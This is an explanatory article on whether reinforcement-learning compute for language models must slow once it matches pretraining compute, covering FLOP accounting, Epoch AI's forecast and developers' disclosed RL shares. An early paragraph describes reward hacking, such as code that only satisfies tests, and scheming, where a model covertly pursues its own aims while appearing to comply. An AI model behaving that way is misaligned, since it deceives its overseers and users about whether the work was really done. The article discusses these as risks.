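# Does reinforcement learning compute growth slow once it matches pretraining compute?

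## What are pretraining and reinforcement learning, and how is their compute counted?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Both stages use computing power (compute), and for years pretraining used nearly all of it. In late 2024, developers began increasing their RL compute roughly tenfold every few months, which was possible because RL was still a small part of the cost of a model. The research group Epoch AI has argued that this pace cannot last once RL reaches the scale of training as a whole. Whether RL has reached that scale depends a good deal on which compute is counted.

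### The two stages

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pretraining, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. The training software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the token that actually came next more probable. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The result of pretraining is a base model, which continues text well but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or work through a long problem.

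All training after pretraining is post-training. Part of it is fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples by the same next-token method. In RL, the model produces its own attempts at a task instead of imitating examples. A program or a judge scores the attempts, and the update makes the better ones more probable. One complete attempt is an episode, or rollout. The task setting and its scorer together form an RL environment.

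RL is outcome-based when the reward depends on the final result and not on the steps taken to reach it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move of the solution was right and 0 otherwise. The models wrote out candidate lines of play before moving, but the reward did not depend on those lines. In programming, the equivalent result is whether the code passes its tests.

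In practice, rewards can depend on more than whether the answer is correct. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus is a 14-billion-parameter model that had a short phase of RL on mathematics problems. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) says the scorer extracted the final answer and compared it with the known one. A correct answer earned between 0.5 and 1, with less for very long responses. A wrong answer earned between −1 and −0.5, with the shortest responses scoring lowest. An attempt that broke the required format got a flat −0.5 or −1 instead, whatever its answer. There was also a small penalty for repetition, but the final answer had the most influence on the reward for a properly formatted attempt.

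An outcome reward does not depend on how the model reached the outcome. Code that solves the problem and code that only detects and satisfies the tests earn the same score, so the update reinforces both. More RL gives training more chances to reinforce strategies that nobody wanted, which is why people who worry about scheming care about the amount of RL. A model might become reward-seeking, doing what it expects the grader to reward even when its users want something else. A more serious worry is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims while appearing to comply, because appearing to comply scores well. Developers already expect the milder problem of reward-seeking. For example, Abdin and colleagues chose a rule-based scorer partly to avoid "reward hacking", in which a model exploits flaws in a learned scorer. Experiments are needed to find out whether RL produces scheming.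 Compute is at best a rough proxy for how strongly training shapes a model's behavior, but outsiders can sometimes estimate it.

### What happens in one step of RL

RL runs as a loop, which *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) breaks into these steps. The software draws a batch of tasks, the current model generates several attempts at each, and the scorer grades them. The training software then turns the grades into a signal, updates the parameters, copies them to the machines that generate text, and starts again.

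A common way of turning grades into a signal is to compare each attempt with the others at the same task:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage, which determines how strongly the update makes that attempt more or less likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, of which two succeed (reward 1) and six fail (reward 0). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group even though generating it used compute.

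Generating text takes most of the time in such a step. Gholipour and colleagues collected earlier measurements in which generation took roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, more than 90% of the step time. In their own tests, it took 49% with fairly short answers and 58% with longer ones. Tasks in which the model runs tools and reads the results over many turns are also slow. In a coding experiment in *PEARL* (2026), generation took 81.8% of the running time even though it had four times as many GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) as the update.

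Generation is slow because each token depends on the ones before it, so the chips must produce an attempt one token at a time. In the simplest setup, the whole step also waits for the longest attempt to finish. The update can process many tokens at once because the text is already written, so it takes less time than generation even though it requires more arithmetic.

### Counting the arithmetic

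The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is a total number of FLOP. (Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which is a speed.)

Running one token through a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about 4 more. That gives the standard rule of thumb, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out as one of the methods behind its database of AI models:

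$$\text{training FLOP} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any given token, so only those active parameters count toward training compute. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Its pretraining took about 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

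The compute count for RL includes generating tokens as well as training on them. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, for a total of 8. Some methods also run a frozen copy of the model over the same text to keep the trained version from drifting too far from it, and Shen and colleagues count 10 in that case. When the total is 8, training accounts for three quarters of the compute, even though generation takes most of the time.

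Both facts hold because chips do far less arithmetic per second while generating. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pretraining achieves 15–35% of a chip's theoretical speed. For RL, it gives 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix, which suggests that outsiders know this number poorly.

A model's RL share is its RL compute divided by the sum of its pretraining and RL compute, all measured in the same unit. At parity, the two are equal and the RL share is 50%. Many published figures instead give RL compute as a percentage of pretraining compute. If that percentage is 20%, the RL share is about 17%.

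Pretraining and reinforcement learning can use equal compute without shaping the model equally, because they differ in how much the model can learn from each FLOP. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, centers on this difference. Pretraining gives the model a right answer at every token, while an outcome reward gives it one score at the end of an episode that may run to many thousands of tokens.

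### A worked example

Phi-4-reasoning-plus is a convenient model to practise on, since Microsoft published most of the inputs. The RL phase ran for 90 steps. Each step used 64 problems, with 8 attempts at each, which makes 46,080 attempts in all. Epoch AI takes the average attempt to be 10,000 tokens long and gets:

- 90 × 64 × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 460 million tokens
- 6 × 14 billion parameters × 460 million tokens ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

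The figure of 10,000 tokens per response is a guess based on the visual midpoint of a graph of response lengths, and Epoch AI says the true average is unclear. The guess cannot be too low by much more than a factor of three, because the training setup cut responses off at about 31,000 tokens. If every response had reached that limit, the total would have been about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The rule of 6 also leaves out the compute used to generate responses. Abdin and colleagues used a method with a frozen reference copy of the model, so a fuller count would use 10 instead of 6, which raises the original estimate to about 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

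Neither correction matters much here. Epoch AI estimates that this RL phase used less than 0.01% as much compute as the model's pretraining, and with both corrections at their largest the figure would still be under 0.1%. Yet those 90 steps raised the model's score on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, by more than 10%, so a good benchmark result is weak evidence that a model was trained with a lot of RL compute.

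### Why published figures disagree

Some sources count compute in FLOP and others in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. Converting between them requires an assumption about how close the chips came to their peak speed. Nvidia reported 140,000 GPU-hours of RL for its Llama-Nemotron Ultra model. Epoch AI assumed that the chips ran at 30% of peak speed and estimated 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At 10%, which is quite possible for RL, the estimate would be a third as large. The conversion also depends on the type of chip, since newer chips do more computation in an hour.

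Two estimates of DeepSeek's RL compute as a share of pretraining differ by about a factor of five. Early in 2025, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated the compute for the first RL phase behind the company's R1 model, which produced a version called R1-Zero. He assumed 8,000 steps, 1,024 problems per step, 64 attempts at each problem and 4,000 tokens per attempt, and reached about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly a fifth of pretraining. He took the number of problems and attempts from DeepSeek's earlier work and flagged this as his largest uncertainty. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites DeepSeek's own paper for a figure of 100,000 GPU-hours for the same phase, which is 3.75% of pretraining.

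The choice of unit cannot explain this gap. RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does, so it should look bigger in GPU-hours than in FLOP, but here it looks about five times smaller. Performing Erdil's total of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 100,000 GPU-hours would also take about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second from every chip, which is more than the peak of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ that he gives. His estimate was almost certainly too high, most likely because the borrowed batch size was wrong. Outside estimates for companies that disclose less than DeepSeek deserve at least as much caution.

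Researchers also disagree on how to count RL compute. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) counts 6 FLOP per parameter per token, with no separate term for generation. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts 2 FLOP per parameter for each generated token and, separately, 6 for each token used in the update. Counting them separately matters when a developer discards many attempts. If only a quarter of the generated tokens go into the update, the total falls from 8 FLOP per parameter per generated token to 3.5, and generation makes up more than half of it. These differences change the result by a factor of about two, which is small next to a tenfold jump between models but large enough to change whether a model's RL compute is above or below its pretraining compute.

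It makes a bigger difference whether a figure covers only the final run, which produced the released model, or also the experiments that came before. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs, including both pretraining and post-training, took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. Their estimates for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, over roughly the following year, are 12.3% and 22.6%. There is no public breakdown of the remainder between pretraining experiments and RL experiments. The compute counted for the final run can also vary slightly, because a run may continue past the released version. Microsoft released the step-90 version of Phi-4-reasoning-plus from a run that continued to at least step 125.

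"Post-training compute" may also include more than RL. Before its RL phase, the Phi model was fine-tuned on 16 billion tokens of worked examples. By the rule of 6, that took about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 35 times the RL estimate. The examples came from OpenAI's o3-mini, and neither number includes the compute used to train o3-mini.

The term "training compute" can be ambiguous. When OpenAI announced o3, it showed a chart on which o3 had ten times the training compute of its predecessor, o1, but the presenters did not say whether this meant RL compute or total training compute. Epoch AI concluded that it was almost certainly RL compute, because the chart included an early version of o1 that scored around 25% on AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model with so little total training compute could hardly have scored that high. The best-known figure for the growth of RL compute depends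 on this inference, which is good but not certain.

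## What is the argument that RL compute growth must slow?

In May 2025, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, thought developers could scale up RL further, but probably not by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would match the compute of the largest training runs within perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only about as fast as those runs, roughly fourfold a year.

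The argument has four premises: RL began as a small part of training, it was growing very fast, total training compute was growing much more slowly, and a part cannot grow faster than the whole for long. The last premise is arithmetic, but the other three are estimates, and the evidence for them varies a lot in quality.

### RL began small

Until September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The article gives the example of a developer that spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which popularized the term "reasoning model" for a model trained with RL to work through a problem at length before answering.

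Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the same situation in January 2025. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he wrote that spending on the RL stage was "small for all players" and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Companies were working to raise the figure to "hundreds of millions and billions". He called this moment a "crossover point" because RL was still so cheap to scale that several companies could produce good reasoning models at once, not because RL had overtaken pretraining. He expected this period to end quickly.

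Josh You converted Amodei's "hundreds of millions" of dollars for RL into more than 10²⁶ FLOP, based on the cost of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. He could not tell whether Amodei's $1 million figure described a real model, and Amodei was presumably guessing about his competitors. Still, an RL budget in the hundreds of millions would require total spending to rise, not just a shift of money from pretraining to RL. Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model, at a few tens of millions of dollars, and the RL budget alone would be several times that.

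Josh You based his FLOP figure on DeepSeek-R1, which scored about as well as o1. He used Erdil's estimate that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, some 20% of its pretraining compute. DeepSeek later published the numbers that Erdil had to guess. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 32 questions per training step with 16 attempts at each, or 512 attempts per step, whereas Erdil had assumed 65,536. Over 10,400 steps, the model made about 5.3 million attempts, roughly a hundredth of Erdil's total.

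With Erdil's average of 4,000 tokens per attempt and 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, that comes to about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the average was 10,000 tokens, it comes to 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. Either way, the RL phase used less than 0.5% as many FLOP as pretraining.

The phase looks larger when measured in chip time. Khatri and colleagues cite this figure, which is nearly 4% of pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that producing the final R1 model took another 41,000 GPU-hours, plus 5,000 to create fine-tuning data. At $2 per GPU-hour, everything after pretraining cost $294,000. Erdil had guessed about $1 million.

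The two percentages differ because the chips ran at only about 1–3% of peak speed during RL. Erdil had considered even 5% unrealistically low. Chip time is the better measure for this argument because chips are the resource a developer runs out of.

RL compute therefore started even smaller than Josh You supposed, at least at DeepSeek. This supports his premise that it started small, but weakens his estimate of how close it was to the largest training runs. He thought RL was "probably not many orders of magnitude" behind them because R1 and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra had each used more than 10²³ FLOP for RL. R1 used less than that, and so did the Nvidia model if its chips ran at 10% of peak speed.

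R1's RL compute was also an uncertain guide to o1's. OpenAI charged far more for o1's output, so o1 was probably a larger model, and a larger model needs more compute for the same number of RL tokens. Josh You thought either company could have been more efficient, since DeepSeek had fewer chips and more need to economize, while OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023.

### RL compute grew tenfold from o1 to o3

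The growth rate comes mainly from one comparison. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, four months after the full version of o1, and trained it with ten times as much RL compute, if Epoch AI read the company's chart correctly. OpenAI (2025) supports that reading in its release post, where it describes retracing the path of pretraining, "this time in RL", and adding an order of magnitude of training compute. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches o3 and o4-mini, AI models that think with images*, OpenAI's researchers said at the press conference that the increase was more than tenfold.

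The base models also suggest that the tenfold figure refers to RL compute. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, a tenfold rise in total compute from o1 to o3 would mean that RL on o3 used at least nine times as much compute as pretraining, and hardly anyone believes it used that much. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) thought that o3 probably used a newer base model, GPT-4.1, but he also read the tenfold figure as RL compute.

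The estimated growth rate depends on which o1 release is the starting point. The tenfold increase took four months from the full o1, or 1,000-fold a year, but seven months from o1-preview, or about 50-fold a year. Release dates are also a poor guide to when training happened, and one interval cannot establish a trend. Josh You allowed for some of this uncertainty by using a range of three to five months.

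There is indirect evidence of a second jump in RL compute between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which came out less than four months apart. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared their published results and found that o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two benchmarks. He writes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that this would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, since the step from o1 to o3 had produced a similar gap. But better algorithms or data could also explain the gap, and OpenAI has not published the RL compute for either model.

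Developers could plausibly scale up RL compute rapidly in 2025 because they already had the resources. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, said that reasoning had an "overhang of compute, data, and algorithmic efficiency improvements", as quoted in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. Such an overhang allows fast growth until it runs out.

### Total training compute grew much more slowly

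Josh You assumed that total training compute grows about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a slightly higher estimate of fivefold a year since 2020 for frontier language models, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

The growth comes from using more chips, using better chips and training for longer. Training time cannot keep growing forever, because a developer that trains for too long ends up with a model built on old methods and hardware. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and puts the sensible limit at around nine months, which frontier runs would reach around 2027. Without increases in training time, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold. Greenblatt reached a similar figure of 3.5-fold by multiplying growth in spending (2.6-fold a year) by growth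 in computation per dollar (1.35-fold).

These rates describe the largest training runs, which do not always produce the best models. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. That is growth of at most about 1.6-fold a year. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it, because OpenAI chose to scale post-training on a smaller model. If the relevant total is the compute used to train a company's flagship model, not the largest run anywhere, RL compute may have less room to grow than the headline rate suggests.

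### A part cannot outgrow the whole

Let $T$ be the compute used to train a model, counting only pretraining and RL, and let $s$ be the RL share. RL compute is then $R = sT$. Comparing an earlier model (1) with a later one (2) gives:

$$\frac{R_2}{R_1} = \frac{T_2}{T_1} \times \frac{s_2}{s_1}$$

Growth in RL compute equals growth in total compute times growth in RL's share of it. Total compute can keep rising as long as someone pays for it, but RL's share cannot exceed 100%. If RL starts at a share $s$, moving compute out of pretraining can multiply RL compute by at most $1/s$. That is a factor of 100 from a share of 1%, 10 from 10%, and 2 from 50%, where RL matches pretraining.

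Suppose RL compute grows tenfold every four months while total training compute grows fourfold a year. RL's share of the total would then grow 250-fold a year. Starting from 1%, it would reach 100% in ten months. Starting from 10% would take five months, and starting from 50%, where RL matches pretraining, would take about six weeks.

No developer would raise RL's share to 100%, since RL needs a base model to work on. RL also works better on a strong base model because, as Erdil points out, such a model succeeds more often at the start of RL, so there are more rewards to learn from. The practical ceiling is therefore below 100%, though the identity doesn't determine how far below.

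RL compute keeps growing after it reaches parity with pretraining compute, and parity is not itself a threshold. Suppose total training compute grows fourfold every year while the RL share goes from 1% to 50% in the first year, to 80% in the second and to 90% in the third. RL compute then grows 200-fold, 6.4-fold and 4.5-fold. Most of the slowdown comes between the first and second years, but RL compute still grows faster than the total as long as its share is rising. Parity is a useful marker because by then RL has used up most of the growth it can get from taking a larger share of compute.

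### What the next tenfold increase costs

The same arithmetic shows how much total compute must grow to scale up RL on a base model of fixed size. Multiplying RL compute by ten adds nine times the current amount, so the total grows by a factor of $1 + 9s$. The table sets pretraining compute at 1. Its last column shows how long total compute would take to grow by that factor if it quadrupled every year.

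| RL compute, before and after | RL share, before and after | Increase in total compute | Time needed at fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.1 | 1% → 9% | 1.09× | 3 weeks |
| 0.1 → 1 | 9% → 50% | 1.8× | 5 months |
| 1 → 10 | 50% → 91% | 5.5× | 15 months |
| 10 → 100 | 91% → 99% | 9.2× | 19 months |

The first row, an increase in total cost of about 10%, is close to what Ord supposes for the step from o1 to o3. A developer could cover that without a larger budget. The second row nearly doubles the total cost. Once RL compute matches pretraining compute, another tenfold increase in RL makes the total cost 5.5 times that of the previous model, and with further tenfold increases the multiplier approaches ten.

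Ord makes the same point with larger numbers. He estimates that by November 2025 developers had increased RL compute about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another million-fold increase would multiply that cost by about a million.

The last column also gives a rough upper limit on how fast RL compute can grow. At these rates, a developer that puts all new compute into RL can go from a tenth of its pretraining compute to matching it in five months, but the next tenfold increase takes 15 months. If the developer instead keeps splitting compute evenly between RL and pretraining, RL compute takes about 20 months to grow tenfold, the same as total compute.

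### When RL would catch up

To estimate when the slowdown would come, Josh You needed to know the gap between RL compute and the largest training runs, and how fast it was closing. The largest runs used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and The Decoder's summary of his analysis, *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, gives xAI's Grok 3 as an example. The gap between 6 × 10²³ FLOP of RL and 10²⁶ FLOP is about 170-fold.

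The target moves while RL closes in on it. If RL grows tenfold every $m$ months and the total grows fourfold a year, the catch-up time in months is:

$$t = \frac{\log_{10}(\text{gap})}{\frac{1}{m} - \frac{\log_{10} 4}{12}}$$

With $m = 4$, RL compute grows by 0.25 orders of magnitude a month and total compute by 0.05. The gap of 2.2 orders of magnitude therefore shrinks by 0.2 a month and closes in 11 months. The table repeats the calculation for three growth rates and three versions of the DeepSeek figure. The middle row converts DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours to FLOP at the efficiency of its pretraining, so that the figure reflects chip time.

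| RL compute at the start | 10× every 3 months | 10× every 4 months | 10× every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²³ FLOP (Erdil's estimate) | 8 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP (chip time) | 10 months | 15 months | 19 months |
| 10²² FLOP (arithmetic actually done) | 14 months | 20 months | 27 months |

Counting from May 2025, the dates in the top row run from January to August 2026, which matches Josh You's forecast that RL would probably converge with the frontier "by 2026". The correction to the DeepSeek estimate moves the date little, because even if RL started 60 times lower, growth this fast would make up the difference in six to twelve months.

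The growth rate of RL compute matters more. If the step from o1 to o3 took seven months, the top-row figure becomes 24 months. If total compute grows fivefold a year instead of fourfold, the 11-month case lengthens by only about two weeks. Growth in total compute matters much more afterwards, when it sets the pace for RL.

The calculation is slightly inconsistent, because RL compute cannot equal a total that includes it. RL would reach 50% of the total one to two months before the dates in the table.

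Greenblatt, writing the same month as Josh You, guessed instead that RL on o3 had probably used about as much chip time as the pretraining of GPT-4. He thought companies could scale RL around 30-fold with the chips they already had. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months, it would reach that limit in about half a year, or slightly over seven months if total compute grew 3.5-fold a year in the meantime. Greenblatt did not use the DeepSeek estimate, so his agreement with You on timing is some evidence for it, though both men were guessing about OpenAI's compute.

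In September 2025, Epoch AI repeated the argument and said that current growth rates probably could not last "much more than a year". That deadline was a few months later than the one in Josh You's version. The difference is well within the uncertainty in the table, but a forecast deserves some suspicion if its deadline keeps moving later.

### Slower RL growth and slower AI progress

The argument contains three claims that need different kinds of evidence, though people often treat it as a single claim that RL scaling is about to end and that AI progress will end with it.

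RL compute is part of total training compute, so it cannot grow faster than the total forever. This is true regardless of what anyone discovers about RL, but it doesn't show when RL compute growth must slow, and it doesn't limit how large the total can become.

The claim that growth will slow around parity is a prediction about what companies will do, and they could slow down earlier. Josh You warned that developers might run short of problems, since it is hard to find or write enough that are difficult and varied. He also noted that experiments to choose problems and scoring methods might cost far more than the final run. If that overhead persists, RL may not scale as far as the compute for final runs would allow. Greenblatt believed that the supply of useful RL environments was already the limiting factor in May 2025, though companies were expanding it quickly.

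The slowdown could also come later than parity. Denain and Wu found that final training runs use only a minority of companies' research and development compute, so a company could enlarge one model's total by cutting back on experiments. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that companies had kept building data centers while their training runs grew slowly, which left spare capacity that could let training compute grow quickly again. Either change would raise the total and let RL compute grow quickly for longer, but the identity would still apply from the new, higher total.

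That AI progress will slow along with RL is a claim about what RL compute buys. The case for it rests on OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3, where scores on a mathematics competition rise in a roughly straight line each time RL compute is multiplied by ten. If that pattern holds, the pace of improvement depends on how often developers can afford the next factor of ten. Going from one every four months to one every 20 months would make the gains from RL compute arrive five times more slowly. (Ord thinks that these gains are expensive even at the old pace.)

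Josh You wrote only that progress "may" slow, and said he knew of no rigorous scaling laws for this kind of training. He was also unsure how well it would carry over from mathematics and programming to less clear-cut work. But he thought better data and algorithms might explain most of the progress of reasoning models, in which case they could keep improving quickly after compute growth slowed. Greenblatt leaned towards that explanation for AI in general. He estimated that better algorithms were equivalent to a 4.5-fold increase in compute each year, and credited them with most of the progress of the previous two years.

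Progress in AI capabilities has not obviously slowed since. After reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. The November 2026 update still describes the rise as linear, although RL compute should have caught up with pretraining compute by the middle of the year under most of Josh You's assumptions. Growth in RL compute may have slowed while something else made up for it, or it may not have slowed yet. A straight line fitted to two years of data could also miss a slowdown in the last few months.

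## Has RL compute caught up with pretraining?

Josh You expected RL compute to reach the scale of the largest training runs by 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, apparently reached that scale in July 2025, but five months later DeepSeek still described a post-training budget of more than 10% of its pretraining cost as large. A single date for the whole industry is misleading, since the forecast was too late for xAI and too early for DeepSeek.

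The forecast also mixes two comparisons. Parity means that a model's RL compute matches its own pretraining compute. Matching the largest training runs anywhere is harder, and a small developer can reach parity with far less compute. The table covers parity because developers who disclose anything usually give a ratio rather than a FLOP count. Where a figure covers all post-training, the table counts all of it as RL, which overstates RL's share.

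| Model and developer | Date | What is known | Implied RL share | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | RL about equal to pretraining | About 50% | Company's launch chart, no units |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 2025 | Post-training under 5% of pretraining | Under 5% | Analysts' estimate |
| GPT-5 series (OpenAI) | From August 2025 | Probably the same base model as o1 | Unknown | Analysts' account, no compute figure |
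| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | Post-training above 10% of pretraining cost | About 9% or somewhat more | Company's technical report |
| Qwen models (Alibaba) | January 2026 | Post-training about 5% of pretraining | Under 5% | Analysts' estimate |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | Early 2026 | Post-training above the base model's pretraining | About 50% or more | Company's claim, reported second-hand |
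| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | May 2026 | 85% of compute went to further training and RL | At most 85%, probably above 50% | Company's product page |
| Most Claude models (Anthropic) | 2026 | Training used less than 10²⁶ FLOP | Unknown | Company scientist, reported second-hand |

### Grok 4 reached parity early

xAI wrote in its announcement post, *Grok 4* (2025), that it had used its cluster of 200,000 GPUs to run RL "at pretraining scale". At the launch, it showed a chart with bars of about equal height for Grok 4's RL and pretraining. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025) described this as equal spending on the two stages and a first in the industry. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI also said it had used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

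These statements imply that Grok 3's RL used about a tenth as much compute as its pretraining. The chart shows equal pretraining compute for Grok 3 and Grok 4, so xAI probably reused the Grok 3 base model or one very close to it. In the five months between the releases, RL compute grew tenfold and its share of training compute rose from 9% to 50%, but total training compute rose only 1.8-fold. Another tenfold increase in RL on the same base would raise the total 5.5-fold.

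The chart had no units, and the RL share depends heavily on which unit xAI had in mind. If the bars show chip time, RL used fewer FLOP than pretraining. RL is about half as efficient as pretraining at the middle of Denain and Wu's main ranges, and about a fifth as efficient based on the range in their appendix. Equal chip time would then mean an RL share of 33% or 17% in FLOP. Chip time matters more for the argument about slowing growth, and by that measure Grok 4's RL was at or near parity with its pretraining.

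xAI also said that new infrastructure and algorithms made its training six times more compute-efficient. If its chart shows "effective" compute, which would include that gain, the RL bar overstates how much computation the chips did. This reading is less likely, because xAI wrote only of "compute" when it described the tenfold increase. But the launch chart is marketing, and it would have looked much the same if RL had used 70% or 130% as much compute as pretraining.

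Grok 4 is also the best candidate for the harder comparison with the largest training runs. Grok 3 was one of those runs, at more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If the bars were in FLOP, RL on Grok 4 used about that much, and RL on Grok 3 used about 10²⁵ FLOP. The Grok 3 figure is about 17 times Josh You's starting point, which was Erdil's estimate for DeepSeek-R1 and was already too high. Even if the chips were only a fifth as efficient during RL, Grok 3's RL used about three times his starting figure. His forecast was too late for xAI mainly because he based it on DeepSeek, which had done much less RL.

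### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google were far below parity

DeepSeek has published more about its training than any other company in the table. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) argues that open models had fallen behind closed ones partly because their developers used too little compute on post-training. DeepSeek responded with a post-training budget "exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost", so in December 2025 a leading open developer still regarded 10% as a lot.

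The RL share could be above or below 9%. It could be higher because "exceeding" sets no upper limit, although a company that had spent 30% or 50% would presumably have said so. It could be lower because the budget covers more than RL on the released model. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, programming and web search, each with a large amount of RL. The specialists then generated training data for the final model, which went through its own RL stage of several thousand steps. The specialists' RL affected the final model only through that data, so whether to count it as the final model's RL is a matter of definition. DeepSeek did not report how the budget was divided.

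The pretraining total also depends on whether it includes continued pretraining, which is further next-token training of an already trained model. DeepSeek-V3.2 started from DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and was trained this way on another 944 billion tokens. With 37 billion active parameters, the rule of 6 gives about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 6% of the original pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V3. Including it would barely change the RL share. However, the compute DeepSeek used in this stage to adapt the model to a new attention mechanism (the part of the network that relates tokens to one another) was not far below the total for post-training.

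Everything DeepSeek did after pretraining to produce R1 in January 2025 took about 5.5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. If V3.2's post-training compute was only slightly above 10% of its pretraining compute, post-training roughly doubled in eleven months. Tenfold growth every four months would have multiplied it by more than 500 and left it about 30 times as large as pretraining. DeepSeek's growth was therefore far slower than that, whatever OpenAI and xAI were doing in 2025. Its post-training compute was also still far below its pretraining compute, so the ceiling described in the argument cannot explain the slower growth.

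Alibaba and Google seem to have been lower still. In January 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that Alibaba's Qwen team was using about 5% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, and described most Chinese developers as still early in scaling RL. It estimated that the figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was "likely under 5%" at launch. Google had scaled up post-training for Gemini 3, but SemiAnalysis still thought the amount was small compared with other leading developers.

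Outsiders made these estimates and give no calculation for them, and Erdil's fivefold error about DeepSeek is a reason for caution. Still, an error of that size would leave both companies with an RL share of 20% or less. Google also had one of the strongest models at the time, so a developer could compete at the frontier in 2025 with far less RL compute than pretraining compute.

### Cursor passed parity on other companies' base models

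The highest shares come from Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool and trains its own models for it, called Composer. For Composer 1.5, Cursor scaled RL 20-fold on the same pretrained model it had used for the first Composer, according to Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of the company's announcement. Digital Applied reports that post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. If post-training was almost all RL and only slightly larger than pretraining, the 20-fold increase would have taken RL from about 5% of pretraining compute to about 100% in a single release.

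RL compute can exceed pretraining compute and still be small if the base model took little compute to train, and Cursor did not identify the base model. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison noted that when people asked whether Composer was a fine-tuned open model, a Cursor researcher replied that the company's "primary focus is on RL post-training". Without the base model's size and token count, outsiders cannot convert the ratio of RL to pretraining compute into FLOP. Composer 1.5 is therefore evidence that a developer can use more compute on RL than on pretraining, but it provides little information about how much RL compute that took.

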